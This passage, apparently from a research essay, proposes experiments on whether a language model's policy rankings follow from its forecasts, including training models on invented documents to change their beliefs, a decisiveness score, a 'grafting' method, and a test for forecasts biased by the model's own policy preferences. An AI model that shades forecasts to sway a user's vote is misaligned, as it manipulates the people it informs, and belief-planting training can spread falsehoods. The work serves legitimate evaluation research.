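The test would fail if the model ignored or did not believe the stated effects, which would show up as estimates of bₖ close to zero. The researchers could then change the model's beliefs instead. They could train it on documents in which carbon taxes do not reduce emissions, check that it now predicts this, and elicit the policy ranking again. If the ranking came from forecasts, the carbon tax should fall in the ranking and unrelated policies should stay where they were.

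This kind of training also makes a model's choices less consistent in general. Nutter and colleagues measure this consistency with a score called decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of options, where P is the fitted probability that the model chooses the first option. The score ranges from 0, when the model is equally likely to choose either option in every pair, to 1, when it always makes the same choice in each pair. Training the finished Qwen3-14B chat model on invented documents lowered its decisiveness from 0.65 to 0.33. A carbon tax near the top of the ranking could then fall towards the middle simply because the whole ranking had become noisier.

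Their remedy, which they call grafting, is to train the base model on the documents and add the resulting change in its parameters to the chat model. This left Qwen3-14B with a decisiveness of 0.45. It worked better on Llama 3.3 70B, whose decisiveness fell from 0.85 to only 0.73, compared with 0.42 under direct training. A test of policies should therefore use a large model and include a control version trained on documents about an unrelated subject. The difference between the two versions would be the effect of the belief.

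Neither experiment would show whether the model's values shaped its original forecasts. To test that, researchers could adapt the giraffe question. They would ask how many jobs a minimum-wage increase would eliminate, adding that the user will vote for the increase if the estimate is below 500,000. In a second version, the user would vote for it if the estimate is above 500,000. An unbiased forecaster would give the same number both times. A model whose support for the policy affects its forecast would give a lower number in the first version than in the second.
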